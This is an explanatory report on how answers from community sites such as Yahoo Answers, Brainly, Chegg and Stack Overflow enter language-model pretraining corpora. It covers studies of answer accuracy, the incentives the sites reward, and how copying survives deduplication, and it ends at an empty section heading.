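# What low-quality community answer sites teach language models during pretraining

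## What these sites are and how their pages become training data

On community answer sites, members of the public post questions and answer each other's. Yahoo Answers, Quora, WikiAnswers, Brainly and the Stack Exchange network are among the best known. Since the mid-2000s, volunteers have written many millions of answers on these sites, on subjects from physics to celebrities. Some are excellent, and others are guesses, jokes or mistakes. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, starts out by learning to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection called a corpus. Developers call this first and largest stage of training pretraining. Most of the corpus comes from the public web, including answer sites.

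Whether bad answers affect the model depends on what people wrote, which pages reach the corpus and in what form, what the model learns from them, and how later training changes the habits it picked up. Researchers have mostly measured these things separately, so any account of the whole process relies partly on inference.

### General, homework and specialist sites

Yahoo Answers took questions about anything. *Knowledge Sharing and Yahoo Answers* (Adamic, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) reported that it had about 23 million resolved questions, by far the most of any English-language site of its kind. Their one-month sample held 8,452,337 answers to 1,178,983 questions. Every thread had to open with a question, nobody could answer the same question twice, and the asker could pick one reply as the best. In one thread from the programming category, someone wanted to use C to read a binary file,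 find out its size and copy part of it into memory. One person named the function to use, and another posted eight lines of code, which the asker chose as the best answer. The code works out the file's size but then reads a fixed 5,000 bytes regardless, though it would probably have been enough to get the asker started.

Brainly is a homework site whose questions come mainly from school and university assignments. It began in Poland in 2009, and its users grew from 150 million in 2019 to roughly 350 million in 2020, during the pandemic, according to the encyclopedia article *Brainly*. Volunteers, staff and software moderate the answers. Its co-founder told Education Week (2021) that each question gets at most two answers. In 2020, members of a mathematics forum found questions from the American Mathematics Competitions on Brainly with the correct answers attached. Some answers are marked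 "expert verified", though members can report these as incorrect. Chegg, a paid service, serves much the same students. Adamic and colleagues thought that high-school students looking for easy homework solutions also dominated the mathematics and science categories of Yahoo Answers, a general site.

Stack Exchange is a network of sites that each cover one subject, such as Stack Overflow for programming, and its members vote answers up or down. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), a paper on methods of further training, reproduces part of a page from Stack Exchange's mathematics site as it appears in a real training corpus. The asker has tried two ways of calculating the chance of drawing two aces, two kings and a queen in a five-card poker hand. They give different results, and the asker wants to know where the mistake is, so the document opens with an error that the asker acknowledges.

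Several of these sites have changed or closed. Yahoo Answers stopped taking posts on 20 April 2021 and closed on 4 May because of falling use, according to Engadget's *Yahoo Answers is shutting down on May 4th*. In 2023, Brainly added AI-written answers to questions its community had not covered (Lucariello, 2023, *Brainly Adds AI-Powered Tools to Its Platform*). In 2025 it turned its US service into an AI study product with tutoring and test preparation, while its sites in other countries stayed community-led. Pages from a closed site can still end up in training data, because Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most open corpora draw from, keeps what its crawler fetched, and developers still use crawls that are many years old.

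In this report, "low-quality" describes individual answers rather than whole sites. An answer is low-quality if it is wrong or if it gives readers no way to tell whether it is right. Quality varies widely within a site. Yahoo Answers, for example, helped people with C programming but also had members asking whether a multimeter would work for ghost hunting. "Quality" has a different meaning in "quality filter", the usual name for a rule or classifier that decides which pages stay in a corpus. These filters use features of the text, so a false answer with the right features can pass.

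### One page on its way into a corpus

Suppose a student posts this on a homework site: a car brakes evenly from 20 metres per second and stops after 5 seconds, so how far does it go? The first reply reads "It travels 100 m, because distance = speed × time and 20 × 5 = 100. Hope this helps!" It has two stars out of five from fourteen members, and a comment underneath points out that the car is slowing down. The second reply reads "50 m." and carries a verified mark. The second reply is correct, because the average speed is 10 metres per second. (By the definition above it is still a poor answer, as it explains nothing.)

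The first step in adding the page to a corpus is the crawl, in which a program called a crawler follows links and saves each page's HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers may fetch, and it limits how often it requests pages from any one server. Many pages on a large site therefore never enter the archive, but this one does.

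Next, a program called an extractor turns the HTML into plain text and removes menus, advertisements and other clutter. The choice of extractor affects what ends up in the training data. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compares three that corpus builders commonly use. One of these, jusText, cuts a page into blocks and classifies each by its length, its density of links and its share of common words such as "the" and "of". Another, trafilatura, is designed to keep lists, tables and comments as well. After the output of all three went through the same filters, only 39% of the surviving pages had survived under more than one extractor. On the car page, an extractor that favours full sentences could well drop "50 m." as clutter and keep the wrong answer, which has a verb and an explanation. This is an inference from how jusText works, as the team did not examine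 homework pages.

Most of the signs that would warn a human reader can disappear at this step. Star ratings and badges are often graphics with no text in them. A comment may load only when somebody clicks. An extractor may take the date and the member's rank for clutter. If the short answer does survive, what remains of the page might be this:

> A car brakes evenly from 20 m/s and stops after 5 s. How far does it go? It travels 100 m, because distance = speed × time and 20 × 5 = 100. Hope this helps! 50 m.

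The wrong answer now looks as authoritative as a worked solution in a textbook, while the right one looks like a stray fragment. Some corpora store a few facts about each page alongside its text. According to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of ten corpora, C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl from Google researchers, includes a web address and a crawl date for every page, while OpenWebText and The Pile include neither. In most of the corpora, the recorded date is the day the page was collected, which can be years after someone wrote it. A model sees these details only if the developer puts them into the training text.

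Corpus builders then filter the pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the steps used to build FineWeb, a large open corpus from the company Hugging Face: a blocklist of web addresses, text extraction, a language check, several sets of rules against repetitive or malformed text, removal of near-copies, and masking of personal details. Some builders add a trained classifier that scores each page. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), a public test bed for such choices, and found that a classifier was the most important ingredient of a good corpus. The standard DCLM recipe keeps roughly the top 11% of pages by score. Neither procedure checks whether the answers on a page are correct.

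Deduplication removes identical and nearly identical text, partly to keep the model from memorising repeated passages. A common method, MinHash, reduces each page to a short list of numbers computed from its overlapping word sequences. If two pages have mostly matching lists, they are treated as copies and one is removed. If another site had republished the car page word for word, only one copy would remain, but a page with the same mistake in a different student's words would count as new text.

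Last, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number. The unfiltered DCLM pool has 240 trillion tokens from 200 billion documents, or about 1,200 per document. The car page would be sixty or seventy tokens long.

### Next-token prediction and the later stages of training

During pretraining the model reads the tokens in order and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make this quantity smaller:

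$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_T$ are the tokens of the text, $\theta$ are the model's parameters, and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, given all the tokens before it. The logarithm of a probability near 1 is close to zero, while the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number. The minus sign turns each logarithm into a penalty, and the loss $L$ is the average penalty per token.

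If the model gives "100" a probability of 0.05 after "It travels", perhaps because it gives "50" a higher one, the penalty with natural logarithms is about 3.0. If it gives "100" a probability of 0.6, the penalty is about 0.5. Training on this page therefore makes the model more likely to predict "100" in this context, just as a page with a correct solution would make it more likely to predict "50". The formula compares the model's prediction with what somebody typed, whether or not it was true. The earlier tokens can still make a difference, because the prediction depends on them and they include any clues to the page's reliability that survived extraction.

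A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining. Given the car question, it continues the text the way pages that begin like that tend to continue. Many developers then add mid-training, a late part of pretraining that uses a smaller, more carefully selected mix of data. This mix often includes questions with answers, so the model can see text from answer sites again. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, mainly through fine-tuning and preference training. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, people or other models compare replies, and the model learns to produce more of the kind rated higher. A habit that users notice in a finished chatbot could come from any of these stages, so tests on base models give clearer evidence of the effects of pretraining.

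### How much of this text the corpora hold

Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the leading commercial models' training data comes from these sites. Li, Fang and colleagues observed in 2024 that even developers who release their models for download describe the training data only in coarse terms. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, includes a criterion for disclosing the mix of subjects or source websites, which a broad reference to "internet data" does not meet. Every count below therefore comes from an open corpus or from Common Crawl itself, and applying it to a closed model is an inference.

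Answer sites are a small part of broad web corpora. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) ranked the websites in C4 by amount of text. Google's patent site came first, Wikipedia and newspapers were prominent, and no answer site was in the top 25. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned sample of 200 billion tokens into 24 types of page, including question-and-answer forums. The sample included about 18,500 web domains with more than a thousand pages each and 14.7 million smaller ones.

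Specialised corpora look quite different. *OpenWebMath* (2023) describes a collection of mathematical web pages, which supplied the poker question. Stack Exchange accounts for 18% of its documents and 9.6% of its characters, so Stack Exchange documents average about 4,100 characters, against 7,700 for the whole corpus. The collection also includes Physics Forums, a discussion board, and Socratic, a question site for students. Answer sites can also rank highly when pages are selected for usefulness. In March 2025 the open Marin project took the highest-scoring tenth of its web pages for each group of subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and counted which sites they came from. *Top scoring URLs using MEDU by MMLU Subset*, on Weights & Biases, shows Stack Overflow far ahead in engineering and lists Chegg for the sciences.

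Raw crawls now contain fewer pages from these sites than the sites' fame would suggest. In Common Crawl's statistics for December 2025, answers.com, the later home of WikiAnswers, has 95,571 pages out of about 2.2 billion. The domains of Stack Exchange, Quora and Brainly each have fewer than 94,000. Common Crawl warns that its crawling limits leave prominent sites underrepresented, so these figures are a poor guide to the sites' size.

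| Collection | Domain | Pages | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebMath, 2023 | stackexchange.com | 1,136,407 | 17.99% |
| OpenWebMath, 2023 | physicsforums.com | 300,044 | 4.75% |
| OpenWebMath, 2023 | socratic.org | 133,983 | 2.12% |
| Marin, top engineering pages, 2025 | stackoverflow.com | 718,755 | 2.40% |
| Marin, top science pages, 2025 | math.stackexchange.com | 218,659 | 0.74% |
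| Marin, top science pages, 2025 | chegg.com | 40,781 | 0.14% |
| Common Crawl, December 2025 | answers.com | 95,571 | 0.004% |

Counts by domain also miss text copied to other sites. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) examined a version of FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, that leaves out sites whose owners refuse AI crawlers. That version still contained passages that matched text from stackexchange.com for fifty words or tokens in a row.

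Stack Exchange text also enters training data through the network's data dumps, which are files of its own records. Li, Fang and colleagues note that the builders of RedPajama, an open corpus from 2023, added documents taken directly from these dumps. Wettig and colleagues describe such hand-picked additions as common, citing RedPajama, the training data of Meta's first Llama model (2023) and the open corpus Dolma (2024). They also describe the additions as small compared with the Common Crawl portion. A dump records each answer's score and date, which the crawled car page had lost before filtering began, so a builder can rank the answers or drop the ones that voters disliked.

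## How accurate the answers are and which ones win

The car question above is fictional, and few researchers have checked how often real answers are wrong. Most of them studied Yahoo Answers between 2007 and 2012, and several rated a broader "quality" that included detail, clarity or kindness as well as correctness. The age of this work matters less than usual because old crawls preserve what people wrote in those years.

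### Accuracy on the general sites

Shachaf's *Answer Reliability on Q&A Sites* (2010) is the most direct measurement of accuracy. It compared 1,522 questions from Yahoo Answers, WikiAnswers, Amazon's Askville and the Wikipedia Reference Desk, where Wikipedia volunteers answer readers' questions. Programs collected new questions from the first three sites on 30 September 2008 and the answers that arrived by 18 October. The Reference Desk questions dated from April 2007.

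Shachaf treated each question and its replies as one unit, here called a thread, and recorded whether the replies together were accurate (gave a correct response), complete (covered every part of the question in enough detail) and verifiable (gave a link or reference).

| Site | Questions sampled | Answered | Accurate | Complete | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia Reference Desk | 77 | 96% | 56% | 63% | 76% |
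| WikiAnswers | 605 | 16% | 53% | 77% | 6% |
| Askville | 256 | 74% | 47% | 84% | 43% |
| Yahoo Answers | 584 | 85% | 32% | 75% | 25% |

Yahoo Answers, the most popular of the four, was the least accurate. 75% of its threads were complete but only 32% were accurate, so at least 43% were complete but inaccurate. The most common kind of thread therefore addressed the whole question without giving a correct response.

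The 32% is the share of whole threads judged accurate, not of individual answers. A thread can hold one correct reply and several that contradict it, and Shachaf suggests that such contradictions explain why the "best answers", taken alone, scored slightly higher, at 37% on Yahoo Answers and 50% on Askville. The paper also defines accuracy in a single line, reports no check of whether a second person would have coded the threads the same way, and does not explain how questions with no correct answer were handled. Yahoo Answers had many such questions. Adamic and colleagues saw users ask whether Angelina Jolie or Jennifer Aniston is the better actress at least twice, once drawing 33 replies and once 50. If threads like that counted as inaccurate, the site did better on factual questions than 32% suggests.

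Shachaf reports a p-value of 0.07 for the difference in accuracy between the sites, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. That is weak evidence by the usual standard of 5%. But the p-value is hard to reconcile with the percentages in the table. The paper says the test used 400 cases, but doesn't explain how they relate to the 1,522 questions. A standard test on the table's percentages gives a p-value of about 0.003 if each site contributed 100 threads, and far below 0.001 if every answered thread counted. Sampling error is therefore not a serious worry, though the doubts about what "accurate" meant remain.

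*A Comparative Assessment of Answer Quality on Four Question Answering Sites* (Shachaf, 2011), a follow-up covering the same four sites, reports that extra answers make a thread more complete and easier to verify but no more accurate. It also found no link between a site's popularity and the quality of its answers. It overlaps so much with the 2010 paper that the two should probably count as one piece of evidence.

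Other researchers posted their own questions, sending the same ones to several services. *Predictors of answer quality in online Q&A sites* (Harper, Raban and colleagues, 2008) compared free sites with paid ones. According to the University of Minnesota's summary, *Study finds you get what you pay for with online Q&A sites* (2008), a panel of evaluators judged the answers to 126 questions. The panel preferred answers that had cost $10 or more on Google Answers, a paid service that has since closed. Yahoo Answers, which was free, did as well as Google Answers at $3 and beat both reference librarians and an "ask-an-expert" site.

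The least accurate site in one study beat professional librarians in another, but the two studies measured different things. The Minnesota panel judged overall quality, and the answers it rated highest were long and had many links. The questions asked for opinions and advice as well as facts. One asked which actress spoke the first female line in a talking film, and another asked for the best way to barbecue spare ribs. Twenty strangers could easily answer the second question better than one librarian. Joseph Konstan, one of the researchers, attributed the site's success to the number of people who could answer, which fits Shachaf's finding that extra answers improve completeness.

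In informal tests, too, scores depended on more than accuracy. For MIT Technology Review's *What's the Best Q&A Site* (2006), a journalist asked Askville for the best way to make a grilled cheese sandwich. Three of the four replies gave the ordinary method, which works, but Askville got only one point for the question because the journalist had wanted interesting variations.

### Brainly, Chegg and Stack Overflow

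Nobody appears to have measured the accuracy of Brainly's answers as Shachaf did for the general sites. The closest figure is a deletion rate "as high as 30%", which Frens, Walker and Hsieh (2018) cite from earlier work in *Supporting Answerers with Feedback in Social Q&A*. They take it to mean that moderators find a significant proportion of answers inaccurate or irrelevant.

Moderators may delete answers for reasons other than error, and they may never see many of the wrong ones, so this figure doesn't show that 30% of Brainly answers are wrong. Brainly's help page *Received an incorrect answer* tells users to flag a wrong answer so that a moderator can remove it, so removal often depends on a reader noticing the mistake. The same page says that even a correct answer may be unhelpful if it has no clear explanation. Stack Overflow's *Why and how are some answers deleted*, a guide for the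 version of its software that it sells to organisations, lists inaccurate answers alongside thank-you notes, duplicates and replies that only link elsewhere as candidates for deletion.

Deleting bad answers affects what a model can learn from, because a crawler saves the page as it stands that day. If the crawler saves the page before a moderator deletes a bad answer, that answer stays in the archive. Otherwise, the archive holds a cleaner selection than what members originally posted. No published figure shows how often each happens.

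The earlier work behind the 30% is Le, Shah and Choi's *Evaluating the Quality of Educational Answers in Community Question-Answering* (2016). They collected more than 10 million answers by more than 3 million users of Brainly's American and Polish sites and trained a program to recognise the good ones. Its accuracy of more than 83% is its rate of agreement with quality labels already in the data, not the share of Brainly's answers that are correct. They warn that moderators' assessments are subjective and may be inconsistent. Facts about the answerer and the community's reaction helped the program more than the text did, which suggests that poor answers would be hard to spot from the text alone.

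A longer version, *Assessing the quality of answers autonomously in community question–answering* (Le, Shah and Choi, 2019), adds 7.7 million answers from Stack Overflow and reaches similar conclusions. Brainly supplied data and some of the funding, according to the paper. There is no sign that this changed the results, but an independent audit of how accurate Brainly's answers are would have been more useful than another classifier.

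Frens and colleagues also rated 50 answers themselves, on a scale from 1 to 5. The 50 came from a sample of 273 recent answers by 55 adults who had volunteered for the study and had answered at least five questions in the past month, so the ratings are probably higher than they would be for the site as a whole. The answers averaged 4.25 for "appropriate", which combined being relevant, correct and complete, but only 2.88 for "generalizable", which measured whether a student could use the answer to solve similar problems. These adults mostly gave satisfactory answers that didn't teach much, like the reply "50 m." on the car page.

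The evidence for Chegg is thinner still. Langara College's *How Students Cheat with Chegg Study* (2020), a guide for teachers, describes solutions that range from well explained to "wildly incorrect" and says a scan of customer reviews turns up many complaints about wrong ones. This is one instructor's experience, and the guide gives no counts. It does explain how some wrong answers arise. Chegg's experts often see nearly the same question from several students, and they sometimes miss a changed number or word and post the solution to the other version. Such a page would train a model on a question paired with a solution that may be sound but belongs to a different problem.

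Engineers at Queensland University of Technology found almost 1,200 of their own assessment questions on Chegg, with answers, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers find exam answers for half their modules on Chegg* (2024). The questions came from more than half of the 41 subjects they examined. The audit, whose findings are disputed, counted the answers but did not measure how many were correct. Comparable audits of Quora and Course Hero are scarce, and there is little data comparable to Shachaf's table for 2025 and 2026, when AI was writing some of the answers on these sites.

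### What the sites reward

Yahoo Answers gave its volunteers two points for posting an answer and ten more if it became the best answer, according to *Questioners' credibility judgments of answers in a social question and answer site* (Kim, 2010). As members earned points, they rose through levels that everyone could see. Askers also earned points for choosing a best answer, and other members earned them for voting.

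Under these rules a wrong answer earned the same two points as a right one. Six hasty answers that all lost brought in twelve points, as many as one careful answer that won. Winning was also fairly rare. Among people who had posted at least 40 answers in the month that Adamic and colleagues studied, the most common success rate was about 6 to 8%. At 7%, the average return on an answer is

$$2 + 0.07 \times 10 = 2.7 \text{ points},$$

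and two of those points come simply from posting something. Staying silent earned nothing. The scheme gave members a steady reason to answer and a much smaller one to be right, although it is an inference that this changed what they wrote. Many people answer because they enjoy helping.

Reputation built on such points reflects both skill and persistence. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Answers in Yahoo! Answers*, Chua and Banerjee called answerers "reputed" if they had more than the median of 2,075 points. A member could pass that median with 1,038 answers even if none of them won. The highest score in their data was 874,575.

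High-reputation members generally wrote longer answers, and the study's coders rated their answers higher without knowing who had written them, so the points gave some indication of answer quality. Newcomers wrote more readable answers and were quicker to give facts, lists and definitions.

On Yahoo Answers, the asker chose the best answer or let the community vote. On Brainly, only the asker can award the "Brainliest" mark. People usually ask because they do not know the answer, so although they can tell whether a reply is clear, friendly and relevant, they often cannot tell whether it is true. Kim interviewed 36 people who had asked questions on Yahoo Answers and found that they judged the content of an answer more often than they judged its author, frequently because they had no information about the author. Many showed some critical skill, though, and some checked answers elsewhere.

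Fifteen Brainly answerers told Frens and colleagues that they cared most about providing what the asker wanted. Some askers want an explanation, and others want something to copy. One answerer had learned that the second group dislikes detailed answers: "if you put much effort, and put much theory, they don't like this." Several participants rejected ratings from outsiders because, they said, an outsider could not know what the asker needed. One did not know whether anyone besides the asker would ever read the answers.

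Brainly's star ratings would be a weak signal for filtering training data because they barely separate one answer from another. Of the rated answers in the sample, 87.1% had five stars, 7.7% had three or four, and 5.2% had one. Nearly 43% of all the answers had received no feedback of any kind. The researchers also paid outside raters to score the same answers. The correlation between these raters' scores and the Brainly users' scores was 0.23, so one set accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The outside raters agreed much better with the researchers' own ratings, with a correlation of 0.62.

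### Which answers win

Adamic and colleagues tried to predict which answers would win on Yahoo Answers, using features that don't measure whether an answer is true. They took equal numbers of winning and losing answers, so that guessing would be right half the time, and left out questions with only one answer. Length alone classified about 62% of answers correctly, and longer answers tended to win. Adding the number of competing replies, the number of answers the writer had posted in the category and how many of those had won raised accuracy to 73% for programming and 69% for both marriage and wrestling.

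On the car page, a preference for longer answers helps the wrong one, which gives a formula and a calculation, while the right one gives only a number. Readers may also take the explanation as a sign of confidence. Preferring longer answers is reasonable in general, though, because they have more room for useful detail.

It is less clear whether length is a good guide to quality. In *Predictors of high-quality answers*, John, Goh and Chua examined 1,600 question-and-answer pairs from Yahoo Answers. Positive votes, completeness, presentation, reliability and accuracy were strongly associated with high quality, while length and the writer's number of previous wins were only weakly associated with it. Together with the earlier result, this suggests that length helps an answer win more than it helps the answer be good, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different samples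 and methods. The result for votes is more encouraging, since people other than the asker can vote.

The effect of speed is harder to assess. Chua and Banerjee count promptness as part of an answer's effectiveness. They reason that an asker who has already looked elsewhere gets little from a late reply, even a good one. That is plausible for a student with homework due, but it does not show that early answers win more often. Chegg reported an average response time of 46 minutes, and Langara College recorded one reply that took just over five minutes.

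Kim describes research on another site, AnswerBag, in which askers rated people who drew on outside sources higher than people who relied on their own expertise. This is one of the few preferences in the literature that would clearly favor answers a reader can check. It seems to have had little effect on Yahoo Answers, where only 9% of the best answers in Shachaf's study were verifiable.

Askers also chose best answers for social and emotional reasons. Adamic and colleagues cite an earlier study of the comments askers left when they made their choice. The stated reason was content, including accuracy and detail, in 17% of cases, and socio-emotional value, which covers agreement, feeling and emotional support, in 33%. Those percentages combine all kinds of questions, and a comment such as "thanks, you're so kind" may not reveal every reason for the choice.

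### When the winner is also correct

Adamic and colleagues checked 100 questions each from the programming, cancer and celebrity categories and rated how well each reply answered the question. The winning replies were mostly the best available, and those that were not could still be second or third best. The check was preliminary and the paper gives no percentages, but the result is evidence that askers were not choosing at random.

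This does not conflict with Shachaf's finding that only 37% of the best answers on Yahoo Answers were accurate, because the site could choose a best answer in every thread, even when all the answers were wrong. Losing is also poor evidence that an answer was bad, since only one answer could win even when several were good. This was less of a problem in chemistry, where questions got about two replies each, than in baby names, where they got 24. A model-builder who kept only the winning answers would therefore discard correct answers and keep some false ones.

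Knowledge seems to count for more when a question has a factual answer. Adamic and colleagues compared how widely each person's answers were spread across subjects with the share of those answers that won. In computing and science, people who concentrated on fewer subjects won more often, but the correlation between spread and success was weak, at −0.22. It was −0.13 for family and relationships and −0.01, effectively zero, for sports. If specialists know more, as seems likely, knowing more brought only a modest advantage in the technical categories and none in sports.

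The technical questions were not especially hard, either. Of 100 programming questions that the same team graded, only one required more knowledge than a student with a year's experience would have. Askers may have been able to test some of those answers by running the code, but advice about a divorce can't be tested that way.

Chua and Banerjee made the most systematic comparison of question types. They took 600 questions from WikiAnswers and Answerbag, posted them on Yahoo Answers between July 2011 and April 2012, and waited four days for replies. They received 1,459 answers to 464 of the questions. Simple factual questions received the highest-rated answers, averaging 3.92 out of 5, and questions made up of several linked parts received the lowest-rated.

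The 3.92 is the average of three ratings by the coders: one for content, meaning how reasonable and complete the answer was, one for how understandable and novel it was, and one for social and emotional qualities such as gratitude and empathy. A correct but curt answer to "Where was the 2014 World Cup held?" could therefore lose marks for lacking novelty and warmth, while a friendly, well-written mistake could score quite well. The study shows that people rated answers to factual questions highly, but not how many of those answers were true.

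The problem is especially acute for health questions, because a frightened person may want comfort as well as facts. For *The place of health information and socio-emotional support in social questioning*, Worrall and Oh drew a random sample of 400 best answers from 72,893 health questions posted on Yahoo Answers in April 2011. They had first removed answers of fewer than thirty words and those with inappropriate sexual content, so the sample was better than what a crawler would have found. Forty librarians, forty nurses and forty users of the site each evaluated ten answers, so each answer had only one reader from each group. They rated accuracy and empathy separately among ten criteria, a sensible distinction that most of the other studies lack.

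The scores appeared in companion papers. Worrall and Oh analysed comments from librarians, nurses and users on answers that had all already won. The librarians and nurses had mixed feelings about the answers, and many of them valued the site mainly as a place where people could find support. The users were more appreciative and gave strangers credit for taking the trouble to help.

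## Copied answers and what repetition does to a model

Members of answer sites often paste text from elsewhere instead of writing their own answers, and other websites republish what they post. A model trains on every copy of an answer unless the corpus builder removes the duplicates first.

### How much copying there is

Brainly's honor code forbids members from copying Wikipedia or existing Brainly answers, and from pasting one answer under several questions. An undated guide for Quora reviewers describes a queue of answers that Quora's engineers suspect were copied from websites or other Quora answers. Companies presumably make such rules because people do these things, but we can't tell from the rules how often they do.

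The same question also comes up many times. WikiAnswers let members mark questions as rewordings of each other, and Hugging Face's dataset description, *WikiAnswers*, lists 30.4 million groups of these questions, averaging 25 wordings each. Only 11% of the groups have an answer. If a site or its imitators gave every wording its own page, one wrong answer could appear 25 times. Questions may also repeat on homework sites because a whole class has the same assignment. Of the almost 1,200 Chegg questions that exactly matched the Queensland university's assessments, nearly 400 came from one subject, according to Times Higher Education.

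Text from these sites also turns up in schoolwork. The company behind the plagiarism checker Turnitin compared 33.5 million student papers with the web in 2010 and 2011. According to THE Journal's *Wikipedia Tops List of Plagiarized Sources* (2011), Yahoo Answers accounted for 7.55% of the matches in secondary students' papers and Answers.com for 3.37%, against 7.99% for Wikipedia. A match doesn't show who copied from whom, and the student and the answerer may have used the same encyclopedia.

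In *Wikipedia Text Reuse*, Alshomary, Völske and colleagues (2018) directly measured republishing of Wikipedia text, but did not study answer sites. They compared English Wikipedia with a tenth of Common Crawl, found short runs of identical words, and joined neighbouring runs into longer passages. They found 1.6 million cases of reuse on 4,898 websites, about 0.35% of the sites in the sample. 94% of the copying pages did not contain the word "Wikipedia", so neither a reader nor a model could tell where the text came from. The team discarded short matches, so they would not have counted a pasted two-line answer.

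The best figures for an answer site come from Stack Overflow, because code is easy to compare. In *Code Duplication on Stack Overflow*, Baltes and Treude (2020) stripped the layout and punctuation from every code block and gave each a numerical fingerprint, so blocks matched only if the remaining text was identical. Of 43.9 million distinct blocks, 2.1% appeared in more than one thread. This is a minimum, because renaming one variable changes the fingerprint. One snippet appeared 31 times in two years, mostly in answers by the same user. None of the copies linked to another, and the user rejected the researchers' attempt to add a link.

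Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, used a program that also finds code that is similar but not identical. Of 25,855 Java snippets that probably concerned security, about a third had at least one near copy elsewhere on the site. The team then judged by hand which copied code was secure. Copying did not favour secure code. Groups of insecure copies had 3.8 members on average and groups of secure ones 3.0, a difference that was statistically significant but that the team considered negligible in size.

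The largest insecure group had 32 answers with code similar to an example that makes a program trust any server without checking its identity. Askers accepted 13 of these answers, and 25 had no warning in the text or comments. Some members also pasted code without much regard to the question. Chen and colleagues examined 103 pairs of duplicates, each posted by a single member, and found that 46 did not directly answer the asker's question.

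Bugs spread between Stack Overflow and software projects in both directions. For *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (2018), Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues ran two clone-detection programs on 72,365 Java snippets from accepted answers and on 111 open-source projects, then checked 2,289 possible matches by hand. They found strong evidence that answerers had copied 153 snippets from projects. By the time of the study, 100 of these were out of date, including 10 with bugs. One answer from 2009 still had code for displaying file sizes that the original project had rewritten in 2013 to fix a fault.

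Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019) studied code copied from Stack Overflow in *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*. They reviewed 72,483 C++ snippets that also appeared in at least one GitHub project and found security holes in 99 (0.14%). Those 99 snippets appeared in 2,859 projects, or about 29 each, though the paper's introduction gives 2,589 files. A corpus that includes both sites would contain the same mistake many times.

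### How deduplication works and what it misses

The simplest way to find copies is with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number. Identical texts get identical numbers, so a program can compare the numbers instead of the pages. Ardi and Heidemann used this method on part of Common Crawl to find copied content, including clusters of pages where copying is frequent. But changing one comma gives a completely different number, so the method misses copies with even small edits. Hashing whole pages also misses an answer that someone pasted into a different thread, because the rest of the page differs. Some dataset builders therefore also remove long identical passages within pages.

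MinHash can also catch near copies, because it estimates a quantity called the Jaccard similarity,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of overlapping word sequences in the two texts. Take the sentence "the car travels 100 m because distance is speed times time". It has eleven words and so seven sequences of five words. A copy that adds "hope this helps" has ten sequences, including all seven of the original's, so the similarity is 7/10, or 0.7. The reworded version "it goes 100 m since you multiply speed by time" makes the same mistake but shares no five-word sequence with the original. Its similarity is 0.

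Comparing the full sets for every pair of pages would take too long. MinHash uses a hash function to give each sequence a number and keeps only the smallest number for each page. Every sequence in the two pages' combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the pages share that number only if both contain the sequence. The probability of a match is therefore the pages' similarity, $J$. With 100 different hash functions, two pages with a similarity of 0.7 will match on about 70.

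The builder must then choose a threshold. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) uses sequences of five tokens and treats two texts as copies if their estimated similarity is at least 0.8. This threshold is quite strict for short texts. A page of 70 tokens, about the length of the car page, has 66 sequences. Changing one token in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 61 of 71 sequences in total, a similarity of 0.86. Changing two tokens far apart leaves 56 of 76 shared, a similarity of 0.74, which is below the threshold, so both pages stay in the corpus.

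Alshomary and colleagues found that a different standard hashing method detected only 32% of the reuse that their detailed comparison had identified in a test set, while a method that learned its hash from the text detected 73%. Even the detailed comparison could detect reuse only where some runs of identical words remained, so all three methods would have missed thoroughly reworded passages.

Some people reword copied text to avoid detection. According to the forum thread *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, moderators of a Python programming forum banned a user who reposted other people's old Stack Overflow questions with a link to a spam site. The user had paraphrased the questions somewhat, apparently to hide the copying. SOBotics' *Guttenberg*, a volunteer-run bot, checks new Stack Overflow answers for plagiarism every minute. One of its contributors explained in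 *Check network-wide* that it compared them only with answers to linked or related questions and missed many copies.

### One mistake on twenty pages

Suppose twenty pages have the answer "100 m" to the car question, and all of them originated with one student. Eight are identical, four differ from those by one word, and eight are thorough rewordings.

| Pages with the wrong answer | At first | After exact removal | After near-copy removal |
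|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| One word changed | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Reworded | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 13 | 9 |

Deduplication has removed more than half the pages, but the nine that remain look like the work of nine people. Suppose a tenth page gives the correct answer, 50 m. If each person who works out the problem has a 60% chance of being right, and 50 m and 100 m are the only answers anyone gives, then nine independent answers of 100 m against one of 50 m would make the odds $(0.6/0.4)^{8}$, or about 26 to 1, in favour of 100 m. But only two people worked out the problem, and they disagree, so the page counts give no reason to prefer either answer.

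The pretraining loss includes nine penalties that push the model towards "100" and one that pushes it towards "50", without any such calculation about witnesses. Nine people making their own mistakes would probably have given several different numbers, but copies all give the same one. Copying multiplies correct answers in the same way, so the damage depends on which answer people copy.

### Memorisation and recall of facts

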